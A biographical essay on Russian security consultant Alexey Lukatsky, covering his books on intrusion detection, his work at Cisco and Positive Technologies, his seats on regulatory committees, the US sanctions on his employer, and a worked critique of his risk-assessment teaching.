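# Alexey Lukatsky: his career in Russian information security and his commentary on AI

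## How did Alexey Lukatsky enter information security, and what did his early books teach?

Alexey Viktorovich Lukatsky (Алексей Викторович Лукацкий) is a Russian consultant, author and teacher in information security, the protection of data and computer systems against theft, alteration, disruption and misuse. He worked for many years at Cisco, the American network equipment maker, and later joined Positive Technologies, a Russian security company. At both, his title was security business consultant, a job that involves explaining security to customers in terms of business risk.

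Lukatsky wrote a 600-page book on detecting computer attacks. He has also contributed to Russia's security rules. According to *Lukatsky, Alexey V*, a biography from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on international security, he belongs to a standards committee on information protection connected with FSTEC, the federal service that sets many of Russia's security requirements, and to a central bank working group on the security of the national payment system. He also writes for non-specialists. Lukatsky (2022), *Определение источника кибератак* ("Identifying the Source of Cyberattacks"), opens with a mock film script in which a retired marine, on holiday with his niece, disarms a Chinese warhead with a penknife seven seconds before launch. *Данные без опасности*, an Innopolis University magazine by Evseev, Isaev and colleagues, credits him with the advice that a company should think about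 cybersecurity as soon as it has any information asset.

### A profession coming out of secrecy

When Lukatsky was a student, information security was still a young civilian trade in Russia. Andrei Chapchaev, one of the founders of the cryptography company InfoTeCS, told BIS Journal (2021) that cryptography had earlier been used systematically only by the military and for handling state secrets. In the late 1980s the state published GOST 28147-89, a standard for encryption algorithms, so private firms could now build encryption products from an open document. Chapchaev traces the beginnings of InfoTeCS to this move into civilian use.

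Some of the expertise moved from the secret services to universities with the people who had it. According to his Moscow State University biography, one professor of information security graduated in applied mathematics from the KGB's Higher School in 1969, headed the cryptography department at the academy of the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor, until 1996, and began work at the university in 1997. His career alone can't represent the whole profession, but it shows that such a move could be quick.

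In *Cyber-yesteryear*, his memoir of the early and middle 1990s, Kaspersky (2020) recalls the antivirus trade's humbler beginnings, including a set of small utilities whose file names followed one pattern and a brand name that began as a typing error. MEPhI, Moscow's nuclear engineering university, also founded the academic journal *Безопасность информационных технологий* (2018) ("IT Security") in 1994, which has published technical, legal and educational work since.

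Lukatsky graduated two years after that journal first appeared. PIR Center records that he received his degree in 1996 from MIREA, a civilian technical university in Moscow, in applied mathematics with a specialisation in "information protection", the literal translation of the field's usual Russian name. PIR Center names no employer before Cisco, so his publications are a better guide to his early work.

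### The books

Lukatsky has written five books, according to his 2024 slides. The best documented is *Обнаружение атак* ("Attack Detection"), a 608-page book that the St Petersburg publisher BHV-Petersburg released in 2003. The title is the usual Russian term for intrusion detection, which means monitoring a network or computer for signs that someone is attacking it or has already broken in.

Russian readers already had a free online introduction to network intrusion detection systems, Robert Graham's *FAQ* (1998). It first came out in August 1998 and had been translated into Russian and Japanese by May 1999. Graham added material on the limitations of such systems that October. A list of questions and answers offers much less than a 608-page book, but its quick translation suggests that there was an audience for one.

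Lukatsky's part in a second book, *Атака из Internet* ("Attack from the Internet"), is harder to establish. The book contains work by the security researcher Ilya Medvedovsky. In 2002, the Russian BugTraq site republished Medvedovsky's *Fake DNS Servers in the Internet (DNS Spoofing)* (1997) with a note that the Russian version had been included in this book and two others with similar titles. The note did not list the books' authors.

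Medvedovsky's article gives an example of what that literature taught. Computers on the internet find each other by 32-bit numerical addresses, which people find hard to remember, so the domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. In DNS spoofing, an attacker answers the translation request with a false address before the genuine server replies, so the victim reaches the wrong machine despite typing the right name. In the simplest version, the attacker can watch the victim's traffic and copy the identifying number from the request; otherwise the attacker has to guess it. A defender who understands the attack can look for the traces that intrusion detection starts from, such as two conflicting answers to a single request.

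### Matching known attacks

The standard definition of an intrusion is an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or to bypass its security mechanisms. The intruder may be a stranger on the internet, an authorised user seeking extra privileges, or one abusing privileges the organisation granted. Detection software can monitor for all three from a point on the network, where it inspects copies of passing traffic, or from an individual computer, where it has access to logs, files and running programs.

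*Chapter 9. Intrusion Detection*, from an old CentOS administrators' manual, classifies detection software by method. Knowledge-based systems compare activity with a database of common attacks, while behavioural systems track resource use and look for anomalies. Specialists more often call these methods signature detection and anomaly detection.

Signature detection starts with an attack that somebody has already studied. For example, a flaw in a web server might let a visitor leave the public folder and fetch private files by putting "../", which means "go up one folder", into a request. An analyst writes a rule that raises an alarm when a request to a web server contains several of these sequences in a row. The detector collects each connection's packets, puts them in order, converts the request to a standard form and compares it with the rule. If the pattern matches, the detector records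 the time, addresses and rule name, and a person decides what to do.

Much of the contest between attacker and defender happens in the conversion step, which is easy to overlook. Web software treats "%2e%2e%2f" as another spelling of "../", so a detector that searches the raw text only for "../" will miss the encoded version. A detector that inspects each packet separately will also miss a pattern that the attacker has split across two packets.

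Signatures are very useful in practice because the analyst knows which attack set off the alarm and can check whether the targeted server has the flaw it exploits. But someone must have seen or foreseen the attack to write a rule for it, so a new technique with no matching rule raises no alarm. Neither does an employee who copies a customer database using a valid password and ordinary commands, since no single step looks like an attack.

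### Looking for the unusual

In anomaly detection, the defender chooses something to measure, such as the amount of data each employee downloads in a day, and records it over a period that seems normal. The defender then calculates the average and typical spread of these records and uses them to set a threshold. Any later daily figure above the threshold raises an alarm.

Suppose an employee downloads an average of 200 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 50. These figures are invented and do not come from Lukatsky's book. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, or 350 megabytes, a 900-megabyte day sets off the alarm even if no one has ever described the method of theft.

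The same alarm goes off when the employee downloads a large set of training videos. Ordinary variation also causes false alarms. If daily downloads follow the bell curve, about 0.135% of innocent days fall above the threshold, so a company with 5,000 such employees gets nearly seven false alarms a day from this one measurement. Raising the threshold reduces that number but lets a patient thief take more each day without setting off the alarm. The baseline itself can be wrong. If an intruder was already active during the recording period, the baseline includes the theft, and if the defender keeps updating the baseline, an intruder can push it upward a little each week.

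Whether an alarm is a good sign of an attack depends heavily on how common attacks are, and in most traffic they are very rare. The CentOS manual therefore overstates the value of anomalies in resource usage when it calls them "usually a positive sign of malicious activity".

### Why false alarms swamp real attacks

As a second invented example, suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections, so it raises 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst who opens an alarm at random has less than one chance in a thousand of finding an attack. Examining one day's alarms at two minutes each would take about 334 hours, or roughly 42 eight-hour shifts.

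The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the share of connections that are attacks, *d* for the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* for the share of harmless connections it wrongly flags. Then

P(attack, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in 100,000, the term containing *f* is much larger than the other one. The table shows what happens when the designer improves different parts of the system.

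| Change to the detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*d* = 90%, *f* = 1%) | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| It catches every attack (*d* = 100%) | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| It flags far fewer harmless connections (*f* = 0.001%) | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| Two such detectors must agree (*d* = 81%, *f* = 0.01%) | about 8 | about 100 | 7.5% |

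Catching every attack barely helps the analyst. Cutting the false-alarm rate a thousandfold makes the work manageable, but a rate of one in 100,000 is very hard to reach for any method that looks for unusual behaviour, because harmless users do unusual things all the time. The last row shows why defenders like to combine evidence, such as an odd login followed by an odd download. Its figures hold only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and in practice they often don't. For example, an employee travelling abroad may trigger both.

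A narrow signature usually has the advantage here because few harmless requests contain the exact pattern. Anomaly detection covers attacks that nobody has catalogued, but it takes more of analysts' time. An organisation with the resources for both has good reason to run them together.

### Use and age

Specialists were still citing *Обнаружение атак* thirteen years after the 2003 edition. It is the first entry in the reference list of Branitskiy and Kotenko's *Анализ и классификация методов обнаружения сетевых атак* (2016) ("Analysis and Classification of Methods for Network Attack Detection"), a review that classifies and compares detection methods. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific papers, lists 34 citations for the review on its page for Alexander Alexanderovich Branitskiy. The book's place in the bibliography is decent evidence that researchers regarded it as a reference work,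 but poor evidence of how many students or administrators learned from it.

Any book on this subject from 2003 has aged, largely because most web traffic is now encrypted. At the time, most of it crossed the network in readable form, so a sensor in the middle could compare its contents with signatures. The sensor can still record addresses, timing and volumes, but to inspect the contents a defender must decrypt the traffic or move the detector onto the computers at either end. Many organisations have also moved their systems to cloud services, where there may be no single gateway to monitor.

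The methods for modelling normal behaviour have changed too. In 2017 Branitskiy followed the review with a paper on detecting anomalous connections by combining classifiers, programs that sort connections into categories. By 2023 Get'man, Goryunov and colleagues were writing on the use of deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks, to detect intrusions in network traffic, according to Math-Net.Ru's *Matskevich, Andrey Georgievich*. Lukatsky's present employer, Positive Technologies, is also adopting AI. It told investors in an October 2026 post, Positive Investing's *Как наш бизнес меняется в эпоху ИИ* ("How Our Business Is Changing in the Age of AI"), that it was building AI into its products because attacks now move at machine speed.

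A neural network can model normal traffic in far more detail than an average and a threshold can, and may well lower the false-alarm rate. But Bayes' theorem still applies to its alerts. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless connections in the example above, the analyst still gets 10,000 false alarms a day.

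## What did he do at Cisco, and how did he come to Positive Technologies?

In the job Lukatsky held at Cisco, a consultant asks a customer's managers which parts of the business make money, then works out with them what an attack on those parts would cost and what the law requires. For example, Lukatsky said in an interview with the Innopolis magazine that petrol stations make most of their money on coffee, so they need to protect the coffee machine and the process of paying for the coffee. The consultant also speaks in public for an employer that sells security products, so a talk can be both useful advice and marketing.

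PIR Center's profile of Lukatsky lists Cisco as his affiliation but gives no dates. According to the profile, he joined the think tank's advisory board in 2014, so he was probably at Cisco then. His 2018 slides, *Izmerenie effektivnosti bezopasnosti dlya promyshlennyh sistem* ("Measuring the Effectiveness of Security for Industrial Systems"), are firmer evidence of when he worked there because they carry Cisco's copyright.

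### Cisco's case to Russian managers

Cisco cited Lukatsky's claim that most Russian companies could not yet properly assess how security failures affect their business in a Russian e-book that drew on the same research as its 2017 annual security report. The e-book also included results from Cisco's survey of security chiefs and managers at more than 2,700 organisations in 13 countries, including over 200 in Russia.

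Of the Russian organisations, 42% invested in the newest security technology, compared with 59% elsewhere. Among Russian companies that came under scrutiny after a breach, 20% had radically improved their technology and procedures, half the rate in the other countries. In a random sample of 200, chance could easily move the 42% figure by about seven percentage points either way, so the investment gap is probably not due to chance. But the companies that agreed to take part may differ from those that didn't.

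None of this measures whether a company can put a price on a security failure, which was Lukatsky's point. Cisco also found that 32% of Russian respondents agreed that protecting their own network was complex, against 56% elsewhere, and attributed the difference to groundless confidence. Cisco may have been right, but some of the Russian companies may just have had simpler networks.

Russian companies left 37% of their security alerts unexamined, and one in five received more than 5,000 alerts a day. Cisco concluded that they were overlooking a huge number of real incidents, but the number may have been much smaller than those figures suggest. A company that ignored 37% of 5,000 daily alerts would leave 1,850 unopened. If one alert in a thousand is real, roughly the rate for the unimproved detector in the earlier example, the company would miss about two attacks a day. Those attacks are well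 worth finding, but paying people to open all 1,850 alerts may be a poor way to find them.

Lukatsky is quoted in the e-book as saying that cloud services, mobile devices and branch offices had extended the edge of the company network and given criminals a huge number of ways in. He said many companies still thought a firewall (a filter on network traffic) and antivirus software were enough, and he recommended new tools, in particular DNS protection and network monitoring.

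This was reasonable advice, and Cisco sold both. It had bought OpenDNS, a DNS security company, in 2015. The e-book also warns against buying from too many security suppliers, which is easier to avoid if one supplier has a very broad range, as Cisco did. A reader could accept the e-book's account of the problems and still want independent advice on what to buy.

### Writing the rules

Lukatsky also worked on the rules his customers had to follow. According to PIR Center, he took part in expert reviews of regulations on information security and personal data.

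| Body | What it does | Lukatsky's part |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank working group | Develops security requirements for the national payment system, through which banks and other institutions move money | Member |
| Technical committee 122 | Prepares standards for financial services | Member of the subcommittee on protecting information in banking and finance |
| Technical committee 22 | Prepares information technology standards, often by adapting international ones | Member of the subcommittee on IT security |
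| Technical committee 362 | Prepares standards on information protection, in connection with FSTEC | Member |
| Roskomnadzor advisory council | Advises the communications and personal data regulator on the rights of people whose data others hold | Member |
| PIR Center working group | Discusses international information security and how the internet should be governed | Member from 2012 |
| PIR Center advisory board | Advises the think tank | Member from 2014 |

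Since the profile still has him at Cisco, it is poor evidence that he holds any of these seats today.

The technical committees work under Rosstandart, the federal standards agency. Their members draft and debate standards, which the agency then approves. Most standards are voluntary until a regulator makes them compulsory. For example, the Central Bank later required banks to follow a 2017 standard from committee 122 that sets out basic security measures.

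Committees need people who know how the technology works, and many of those people work for companies that sell it. This creates a conflict of interest, because a rule that calls for a certain kind of product creates customers for whoever makes it. Even a consultant with no influence over a rule's wording learns early what it will require of customers.

But Lukatsky has also criticised some rules. In the Innopolis interview, he said that regulators' requirements were sometimes excessive or ignored how a particular organisation worked, so compliance could cost more than an attack. By his figures, an average Russian company spent 12 million to 60 million roubles on complying with the personal data law, 200 to 1,000 times the 60,000-rouble fine for a leak. He put the average cost of compliance in Europe at €1.3 million and the possible fines at tens of millions, which makes compliance cheaper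 there.

Besides any fine, a leak may drive customers away and forces the company to repair its systems. Russia has also raised its fines steeply since he spoke. Still, the comparison is a fair example of a consultant's work because it puts a legal duty into terms a finance director can debate.

### The move and Cisco's exit

Lukatsky was at Positive Technologies by 2023. The Innopolis magazine lists it as his employer in an issue that also describes police raids from May of that year. Together with the 2018 slides, this narrows his move to a period of about five years.

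Cisco left Russia during that period. Cisco's *The War in Ukraine* dates the company's decision to stop business there, including sales and services, to March 2022. On 23 June it announced an orderly wind-down in Russia and Belarus, Mukherjee reported for Reuters. Data Center Dynamics' *Cisco to quit Russia and Belarus due to Ukraine war* puts the number of local employees in the low hundreds. Cisco offered them relocation outside the two countries.

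The dates don't establish whether Cisco's withdrawal led to his move, or even whether he was still at the company when it left. In the interview, Lukatsky discussed the departure of foreign suppliers only as a change in the market. He said they had held half of it, and all of it in some segments, so nobody could claim that their exit had gone unnoticed.

### Positive Technologies

Positive Technologies grew out of XSpider, a program that scans computers for known weaknesses. Two developers released it for free in 1998, and the company began work in 2002. According to its annual report for 2021, Positive Technologies had 15 products and services and more than 2,300 customers by then, and made 98% of its sales in Russia. The company estimated its share of the Russian market at 60–70% for vulnerability management software and 35–40% for web application firewalls.

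Positive Technologies listed its shares on the Moscow Exchange on 17 December 2021. It used a direct listing, in which existing owners sell their shares and the company issues no new ones. It had already given shares to about 1,400 current and former employees. The number of shareholders passed 44,000 by the following April, and the company put it at 205,000 in June 2023. The company describes nearly all its employees as co-owners, so many of them have a direct interest in its share price.

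Western suppliers' departure was very good for Positive Technologies' business. Maxim Filippov, the company's director of business development in Russia, estimated that they had left behind about 80 billion roubles of a market worth 190–200 billion. A presidential decree of May 2022 added to the demand by barring government bodies, state companies and strategic enterprises from using security products from "unfriendly" countries from the start of 2025. Positive Technologies had employees on Rosstandart committees and in working groups at FSTEC and the Central Bank, and Lukatsky had sat on similar bodies while at Cisco.

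### The American sanctions

The United States had sanctioned Positive Technologies in April 2021, eight months before the listing. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), the company supported Russian government clients, including the FSB, and hosted large conventions that the FSB and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used for recruiting. The sanctions froze any property the company had in the United States and generally prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

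The Treasury named five other organisations on the same day and made more specific accusations against some of them. It accused Neobit, a security firm in St Petersburg, of doing research and development for the intelligence services' cyber operations. It said all the companies enabled those services' cyber activities, but it did not tie Positive Technologies to any particular operation. The announcement contains no evidence for the claims about the FSB or the conventions, though governments often keep such evidence secret.

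Positive Technologies denied what it called "groundless accusations". It said that no evidence had emerged in almost 20 years that anyone had misused its research. It also said that it reported every vulnerability it found to the manufacturer and published nothing until a fix was out, and that its annual forum, Positive Hack Days, was open to everyone.

This only partly answers the Treasury. A company can report vulnerabilities responsibly and still work for the FSB, and recruiters as well as students can attend an open forum. The company said that government agencies of various countries trusted it, but did not say whether the FSB was one of them.

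In November 2021 the US Department of Commerce added export restrictions. In Positive Technologies' *The greater the success, the greater the pressure*, its chief executive, Denis Baranov, replied that all the company's work was strictly for defence and that he didn't know the basis for the decision. The company expected little damage because 97% of its revenue came from Russia and other former Soviet states. The Record's *Positive Technologies says US sanctions had little or no effect* describes both rounds as controversial and compares the company with American contractors that supply security tools to their own government. Some critics thought it unfair to punish a private firm for what the Russian state did with its tools. This is a weaker defence than the company's own, because these critics accepted that the state used the tools for hacking.

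These documents are relevant because Lukatsky now speaks for a company whose links to the Russian state are disputed, but they contain no accusations against him.

### Result-driven cybersecurity

The company's main idea is result-driven cybersecurity. Positive Technologies says that in 2020 it abandoned the older approach, in which software reports incidents while the customer keeps adding protection and hiring staff. Under the new approach, the customer's managers first list the events the business could not accept. Specialists then design and install defences based on that list, and test them by having friendly hackers attack.

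For example, the directors of an imaginary oil refinery decide that a two-day shutdown would be unacceptable. The security team works backwards from the shutdown to the computers that could cause it, then to the accounts and connections an intruder could use to reach them. It closes some of these routes and monitors the rest. It then hires hackers to try to get far enough to stop the plant, without actually stopping it. If they succeed, the team secures the route they used and the test starts again.

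This method is attractive because a director can understand both the goal and the result. With a conventional risk matrix, the director would have to rank the shutdown by likelihood and damage, and the likelihood is often little better than a guess. But this method depends heavily on the list, because if nobody thinks to include the theft of customer records, the refinery may pass every exercise and still have them stolen.

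The company also promises too much. Baranov says the goal is to make unacceptable events "impossible", but no exercise can prove that. If 30 teams attacked the refinery independently, each with a 5% chance of success, all of them would still fail about 21% of the time (0.95 to the power of 30). Thirty failures would be decent evidence that an attack is hard, but a real attacker can keep trying for years and may use a technique that none of the teams knew.

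Lukatsky himself is more careful in his 2024 slides on risk, which describe practical testing by experts as slow, expensive and impossible to do for every risk. The slides also cover a simple alternative to estimating likelihood: before counting any defences, assign a threat a probability of one if an attacker could carry it out and zero if not. He considers this reasonable for a small number of systems and scenarios, or for very common threats, but too expensive in ordinary use. A short list of unacceptable events involves few scenarios, so the method suits it well. But he also names Cisco's security architecture and guidance from FSTEC and the FSB among the approaches that use the method, so it was hardly unique to his new employer.

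### How much his message changed

At Cisco, Lukatsky was already saying much of what he says at Positive Technologies. In the e-book, he complained that companies couldn't judge the business effects of a security failure. In the 2018 slides, he said that how well security works should be measured because nobody sees it when it works well. Result-driven cybersecurity suits someone with those views.

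At Cisco, Lukatsky stressed the need for new tools, but his advice later shifted. In the Innopolis interview, he said that correct basic settings, such as automatic updates and two-factor authentication, stop up to 90% of threats, while expensive "toys" add only 5–10%. This is surprising advice from a vendor's consultant, and it is evidence of his independence.

But in the same answer he called an application firewall compulsory for any company with a website because, he said, 95% of attacks come through websites. He gave no source for either percentage, and the two are hard to reconcile unless basic settings also stop most attacks on websites. Positive Technologies estimated that it had more than a third of the Russian market for such firewalls.

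He also had mixed views of Russian products in general. He judged them technically equal to foreign ones and ahead in some areas, which is what his employer would want customers to hear. But he said most Russian suppliers had a serious problem with ease of use, because they designed for regulators who didn't require it, and that quality would fall badly unless the suppliers competed abroad.

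## What does he teach, and how does he reach practitioners and the public?

Lukatsky says he has written more than 30 courses on information security. He gives the figure in his 2024 slides on risk for a conference at RUSAL, Russia's largest aluminium producer. He also describes himself there as a programmer, administrator, auditor, marketer, salesman, consultant, teacher, writer and populariser with more than 30 years in the field. If so, he started by 1994, at least two years before he got his degree.

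The same slides list him as the author of a project called *Бизнес без опасности* ("Business Without Danger"). The name is a pun, since joining the last two words makes it "the business of security".

PIR Center lists his committee seats but no teaching posts, so his slides are the best guide to what he teaches.

### Deciding what to protect

In March 2018, Lukatsky spoke at the Russian cryptography conference RusCrypto about the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of results come from 20% of causes. He asked whether an organisation needs information security at all, and if so, what it is protecting, from what, why, and who demands it.

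He named fear, legal compliance and economics as three motives for thinking about security. He said that fear was the most popular way to sell it, and that sellers drew on "mythical threats" as well as real incidents. But fear often fails in a recession, when managers have more pressing worries such as a falling currency. The choice of subject suggests that his later advice to get the basic settings right before buying expensive tools dates from his time at Cisco.

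He taught a class on threat modelling at the 2016 CISO Forum, a conference for heads of corporate security. A threat model sets out who might attack an organisation, how, and with what consequences. Lukatsky taught that each organisation must first decide what counts as a threat to it, and that security means protecting the interests of its stakeholders, such as its owners, customers and employees.

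Suppose a newspaper and a drug company run identical web servers. If the servers go offline for a day, the newspaper loses readers and advertising, while the drug company's owners barely notice. They would care much more if someone stole an unpublished formula. The two organisations need different threat models even though their servers have the same flaws, so a general list of current attacks is a poor place to start.

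Such lists are more useful later, when the modeller looks for the routes an attacker could take. An intruder who wants to damage a factory usually breaks into the office network first, then must cross to the network that controls the machinery. In slides on industrial attacks, Lukatsky (2021) listed 11 ways to do this, including equipment makers' access, backup systems, infected websites that employees visit, and USB sticks. He sensibly ended the list with "maybe something else", since no such list is ever complete.

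Those slides, which Kaspersky hosts, carry Cisco's copyright for 2021. They therefore narrow his move to Positive Technologies to between 2021 and 2023.

### The risk matrix

The RUSAL lesson starts with a formula: risk equals probability multiplied by damage. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost 5 million roubles, the expected loss is 500,000 roubles a year. Lukatsky then shows how security specialists usually measure risk, with a matrix of five levels of likelihood and five of damage:

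| Damage | Almost impossible | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Significant | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Minor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Insignificant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The company accepts a risk that scores 2 or 3, monitors one that scores 4 or 5, and manages one that scores 6. It should avoid or resolve a risk that scores 7 or higher, and do so immediately if the score is at least 8.

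If you number the levels from 1 to 5, every score is the sum of the two ranks, although the formula calls for multiplication. The company therefore gives the same priority to a catastrophic but almost impossible event (5 + 1 = 6) and a moderate, possible one (3 + 3 = 6). Multiplying the ranks gives 5 and 9, which puts the moderate event well ahead. Adding can even reverse the order of two events. A moderate, unlikely event ranks below the near-impossible catastrophe when the ranks are added (5 against 6) but above it when they are multiplied (6 against 5).

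Multiplying ranks isn't reliable either, because a rank of 4 need not mean twice as much damage as a rank of 2. Whether adding or multiplying works depends on the probabilities and sums of money behind the labels, which the slide leaves out. Adding ranks gives the right order if each step up on either scale multiplies the probability or damage by the same factor, because log(*pd*) = log *p* + log *d*, where *p* is probability and *d* is damage.

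The next table uses invented figures to compare three events that all score 6. Damage rises tenfold at each step, from 10,000 to 100 million roubles. Yearly likelihood also rises tenfold at each step in the third column, from 0.01% to 100%, but only triples at each step in the last column, from 1% to 81%.

| Event | Product of ranks | Expected yearly loss if likelihood rises tenfold | Expected yearly loss if likelihood triples |
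|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, almost impossible | 5 | 10,000 roubles | 1,000,000 roubles |
| Moderate, possible | 9 | 10,000 roubles | 90,000 roubles |
| Insignificant, very likely | 5 | 10,000 roubles | 8,100 roubles |

The matrix correctly treats the three events alike on the tenfold scale, but on the tripling scale it gives the same priority to two risks whose expected losses differ more than 120-fold. Multiplying the ranks doesn't separate those two risks either, and it wrongly puts the moderate event first.

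Lukatsky doesn't make this criticism. He calls the method a "traffic light", after its red, yellow and green cells, and his objections are mostly about the people who fill them in. The result depends on how skilled the experts are and whether managers trust them. There may be too few experts, interested parties may influence them, and cognitive biases distort their judgement. He also says the method can't assess rare events.

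He comes closest to the arithmetic problem when he asks security specialists whether their "high" risk is the same as the finance director's. Discussing an example from a Moscow exchange, he also says that a three-level scale is not a quantitative estimate. Defining each label as a range of probabilities or roubles would show whether the two "high" ratings match and when adding the ranks is a mistake. He still thinks the traffic-light scale works well enough for a first assessment inside the security department.

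### Estimating likelihood

Lukatsky offers several alternatives to a guessed rank. A company can use its own records, but it needs several years of them and an environment that hasn't changed much. It can survey experts, for example with the Delphi method, in which they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It can also model the attack. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree traces an event forward to its consequences. The slides mistakenly describe both as diagrams of consequences.

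Lukatsky says the statistical approach requires events to be random, independent and identically distributed, and the sample to be representative. A bank that receives thousands of similar fraudulent emails may come close to meeting these conditions. In his view, a company worried about an attack it has never suffered either can't calculate the probability "even approximately" or can do so only through slow, expensive work that is of no use to anyone.

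He is right that such estimates are weak, but "even approximately" is too strong. Suppose 100 similar companies each go five years without a certain attack. If each company had a 0.6% chance of being attacked each year and the attacks were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 500 company-years, so the true rate is probably below 0.6%. This bound is no use if the companies differ greatly or attackers change their methods, as they often do. But it is still more useful than "unlikely" to a finance director deciding how much insurance to buy.

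### Pricing the damage

Lukatsky tells his audience that assessing a risk is pointless if they can't value what is at risk. He calculates total economic damage as *U* = *U*ₚ + *A* × *U*ₖ, where *U*ₚ is the direct damage, *U*ₖ is the indirect damage and *A* is a discount factor. The discount factor gives less weight to losses that come later. With 10 million roubles of direct damage, 6 million of indirect damage and a factor of 0.9, the total is 15.4 million.

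He uses the example of an attacked website to show how a company can improve its estimate of the loss. At the lowest level, the company defends the site without saying why. He illustrates this with a line from *The Three Musketeers*, "I fight because I fight". At the next level, the company says the site is important but doesn't know why. A better method is to multiply the site's yearly income by the share of the year it was down. By this method, an online shop that takes 730 million roubles a year loses 1 million if it is offline for 12 hours.

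The next improvement is to account for the season, since 12 hours just before New Year may cost a shop far more than 12 hours in February. The most detailed estimates also include the average purchase, the type of customer and the length of the sales cycle. These factors can lower the figure as well as raise it, because some customers will come back and buy the next day.

He lists more than 20 possible costs besides lost sales, including investigations, court cases, ransom payments, higher insurance premiums, departing customers and a lower share price. He warns that the final bill can differ from the first estimate by orders of magnitude. A company can base its estimate on other firms' losses, using published research such as Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, or on the value of the asset itself. For information, that value may be the difference between the company's results with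 it and without it. He also acknowledges that some information has no value and that companies protect it out of habit.

Lukatsky recommends only one full method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It splits a risk into how often losses occur and how much each one costs, then breaks these down further. The analyst enters a range for each factor, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Lukatsky calls all the other methods a waste of managers' time, but he recommends FAIR only to people who don't mind that the results may be out of date by the time they are ready. FAIR shows the uncertainty in an estimate, but an analyst who has no data on a rare attack still has to guess the ranges.

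### A short list for the directors

Lukatsky has a joking five-level scale for how maturely companies assess their losses. Companies at the lowest level can't calculate them because they "have little paws", a Russian internet joke about helpless cats. Companies at the second level use traffic-light ratings, those at the third can express losses in roubles, and those at the fourth also consider how much risk they are willing to take. Companies at the highest level have stopped calculating losses because they have a list of unacceptable events, as in result-driven cybersecurity, so the scale also promotes his employer's approach.

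Lukatsky argues that security directors collect every danger they find in the news, vendors' blogs and their own logs, without asking which would hurt the business. Risk managers do ask, he says, but they produce a register of hundreds of entries that takes a very long time to complete. Top managers pay attention only to catastrophes, and their judgement is subjective but quick.

So he starts with the top managers. In a session of two or three hours they usually name six to eight events, such as bankruptcy, the loss of a licence or a halt in production. The whole plan takes seven or eight weeks:

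1. The managers agree the list, set a threshold for each event and decide who is responsible for it.
2. Specialists work out how each event could happen and which computer systems an attacker would have to reach.
3. They describe the company's existing technology and defences.
4. The company sets limits on the cost and length of the work, and decides how much to give to contractors.
5. The specialists write requirements for the departments and contractors that will do the work.

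After that, Lukatsky says, the company takes the "traditional" steps of tightening passwords, dividing up its network, fixing known weaknesses and setting up a team to deal with attacks. An attack should take longer than the response to it. If an intruder needs six hours to reach the payment system and the defenders need nine to find and stop them, the company has to slow the attack or respond faster. He suggests PT Carbon, a Positive Technologies product, for keeping the systems' settings under control.

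The method saves a lot of time, but it conflicts with his own advice. Earlier in the lesson he says that the worst case has nothing to do with risk analysis because it leaves out probability, yet a list of catastrophes leaves it out too. A company can use the list to decide quickly what to defend first, but it still needs some estimate of likelihood to decide how much to spend on each event.

To show that such events happen, he describes a February 2015 attack on the trading system of Energobank, in Kazan. It moved the rouble's exchange rate by more than 15% within 14 minutes and cost the bank 244 million roubles, or 500 million by other estimates. His other cases include a four-hour power cut in a Russian region in 2022 and a poisoning after hackers changed a food factory's recipe. He credits the list to Standoff, his employer's hacking exercise. Only the Energobank case is easy to check,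 because he doesn't name the region or the factory.

His closing slide before the thanks invites the audience to start hating.

### Positive Hack Days

Lukatsky was attending Positive Hack Days, his present employer's annual forum, years before he joined the company. The forum's *Testimonials* includes a 2015 comment in which he says he comes to talk to colleagues and calls the forum one of the best events in Moscow for that. Organisers choose flattering comments, but this one confirms that he attended.

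The forum grew from 500 attendees at its first meeting in 2011 to 3,500 in 2015 and about 8,700 in 2022, according to Brookings' *Russia's largest hacking conference reflects isolated cyber ecosystem*. The 2022 programme had more than 150 sessions, and the speakers included Russia's digital development minister and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova. Brookings found the 2022 forum more nationalistic than earlier ones, in which more foreigners had taken part.

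Brookings also adds to the evidence on the American claim that Russian intelligence services recruited at the company's events. Journalists had reported before the sanctions that several GRU officers had attended. One, who came in 2014, belonged to the unit that later hacked the Democratic National Committee. Brookings accepts that the officers may have come to learn but thinks they were more likely looking for recruits, partly because the US government says so. Their attendance is decent evidence that the GRU was interested in the forum, but it is weaker evidence of recruitment and no evidence about the thousands of other people who went.

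Positive Hack Days was announced for 28–30 May 2026 in Moscow, but Positive Technologies has told security researchers that the event is moving to 2027.

### Speaking to the public

Lukatsky also comments on security for the general press. On 4 June 2026 he discussed online fraud on the state-owned station Radio Sputnik, and the state broadcaster RT reported the interview the same day. He said that no one can defeat cybercrime completely, but that "we" are managing to reduce it. He added that fraudsters constantly study how people behave and use what they learn, so even security specialists can fall for their tricks.

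This is a useful message for the public, because people who think that only fools get cheated may be less careful and more ashamed to report a theft. It also fits his warning at RUSAL that cognitive biases affect experts. His claim that cybercrime is being reduced is harder to assess, since RT's report gives no figures.

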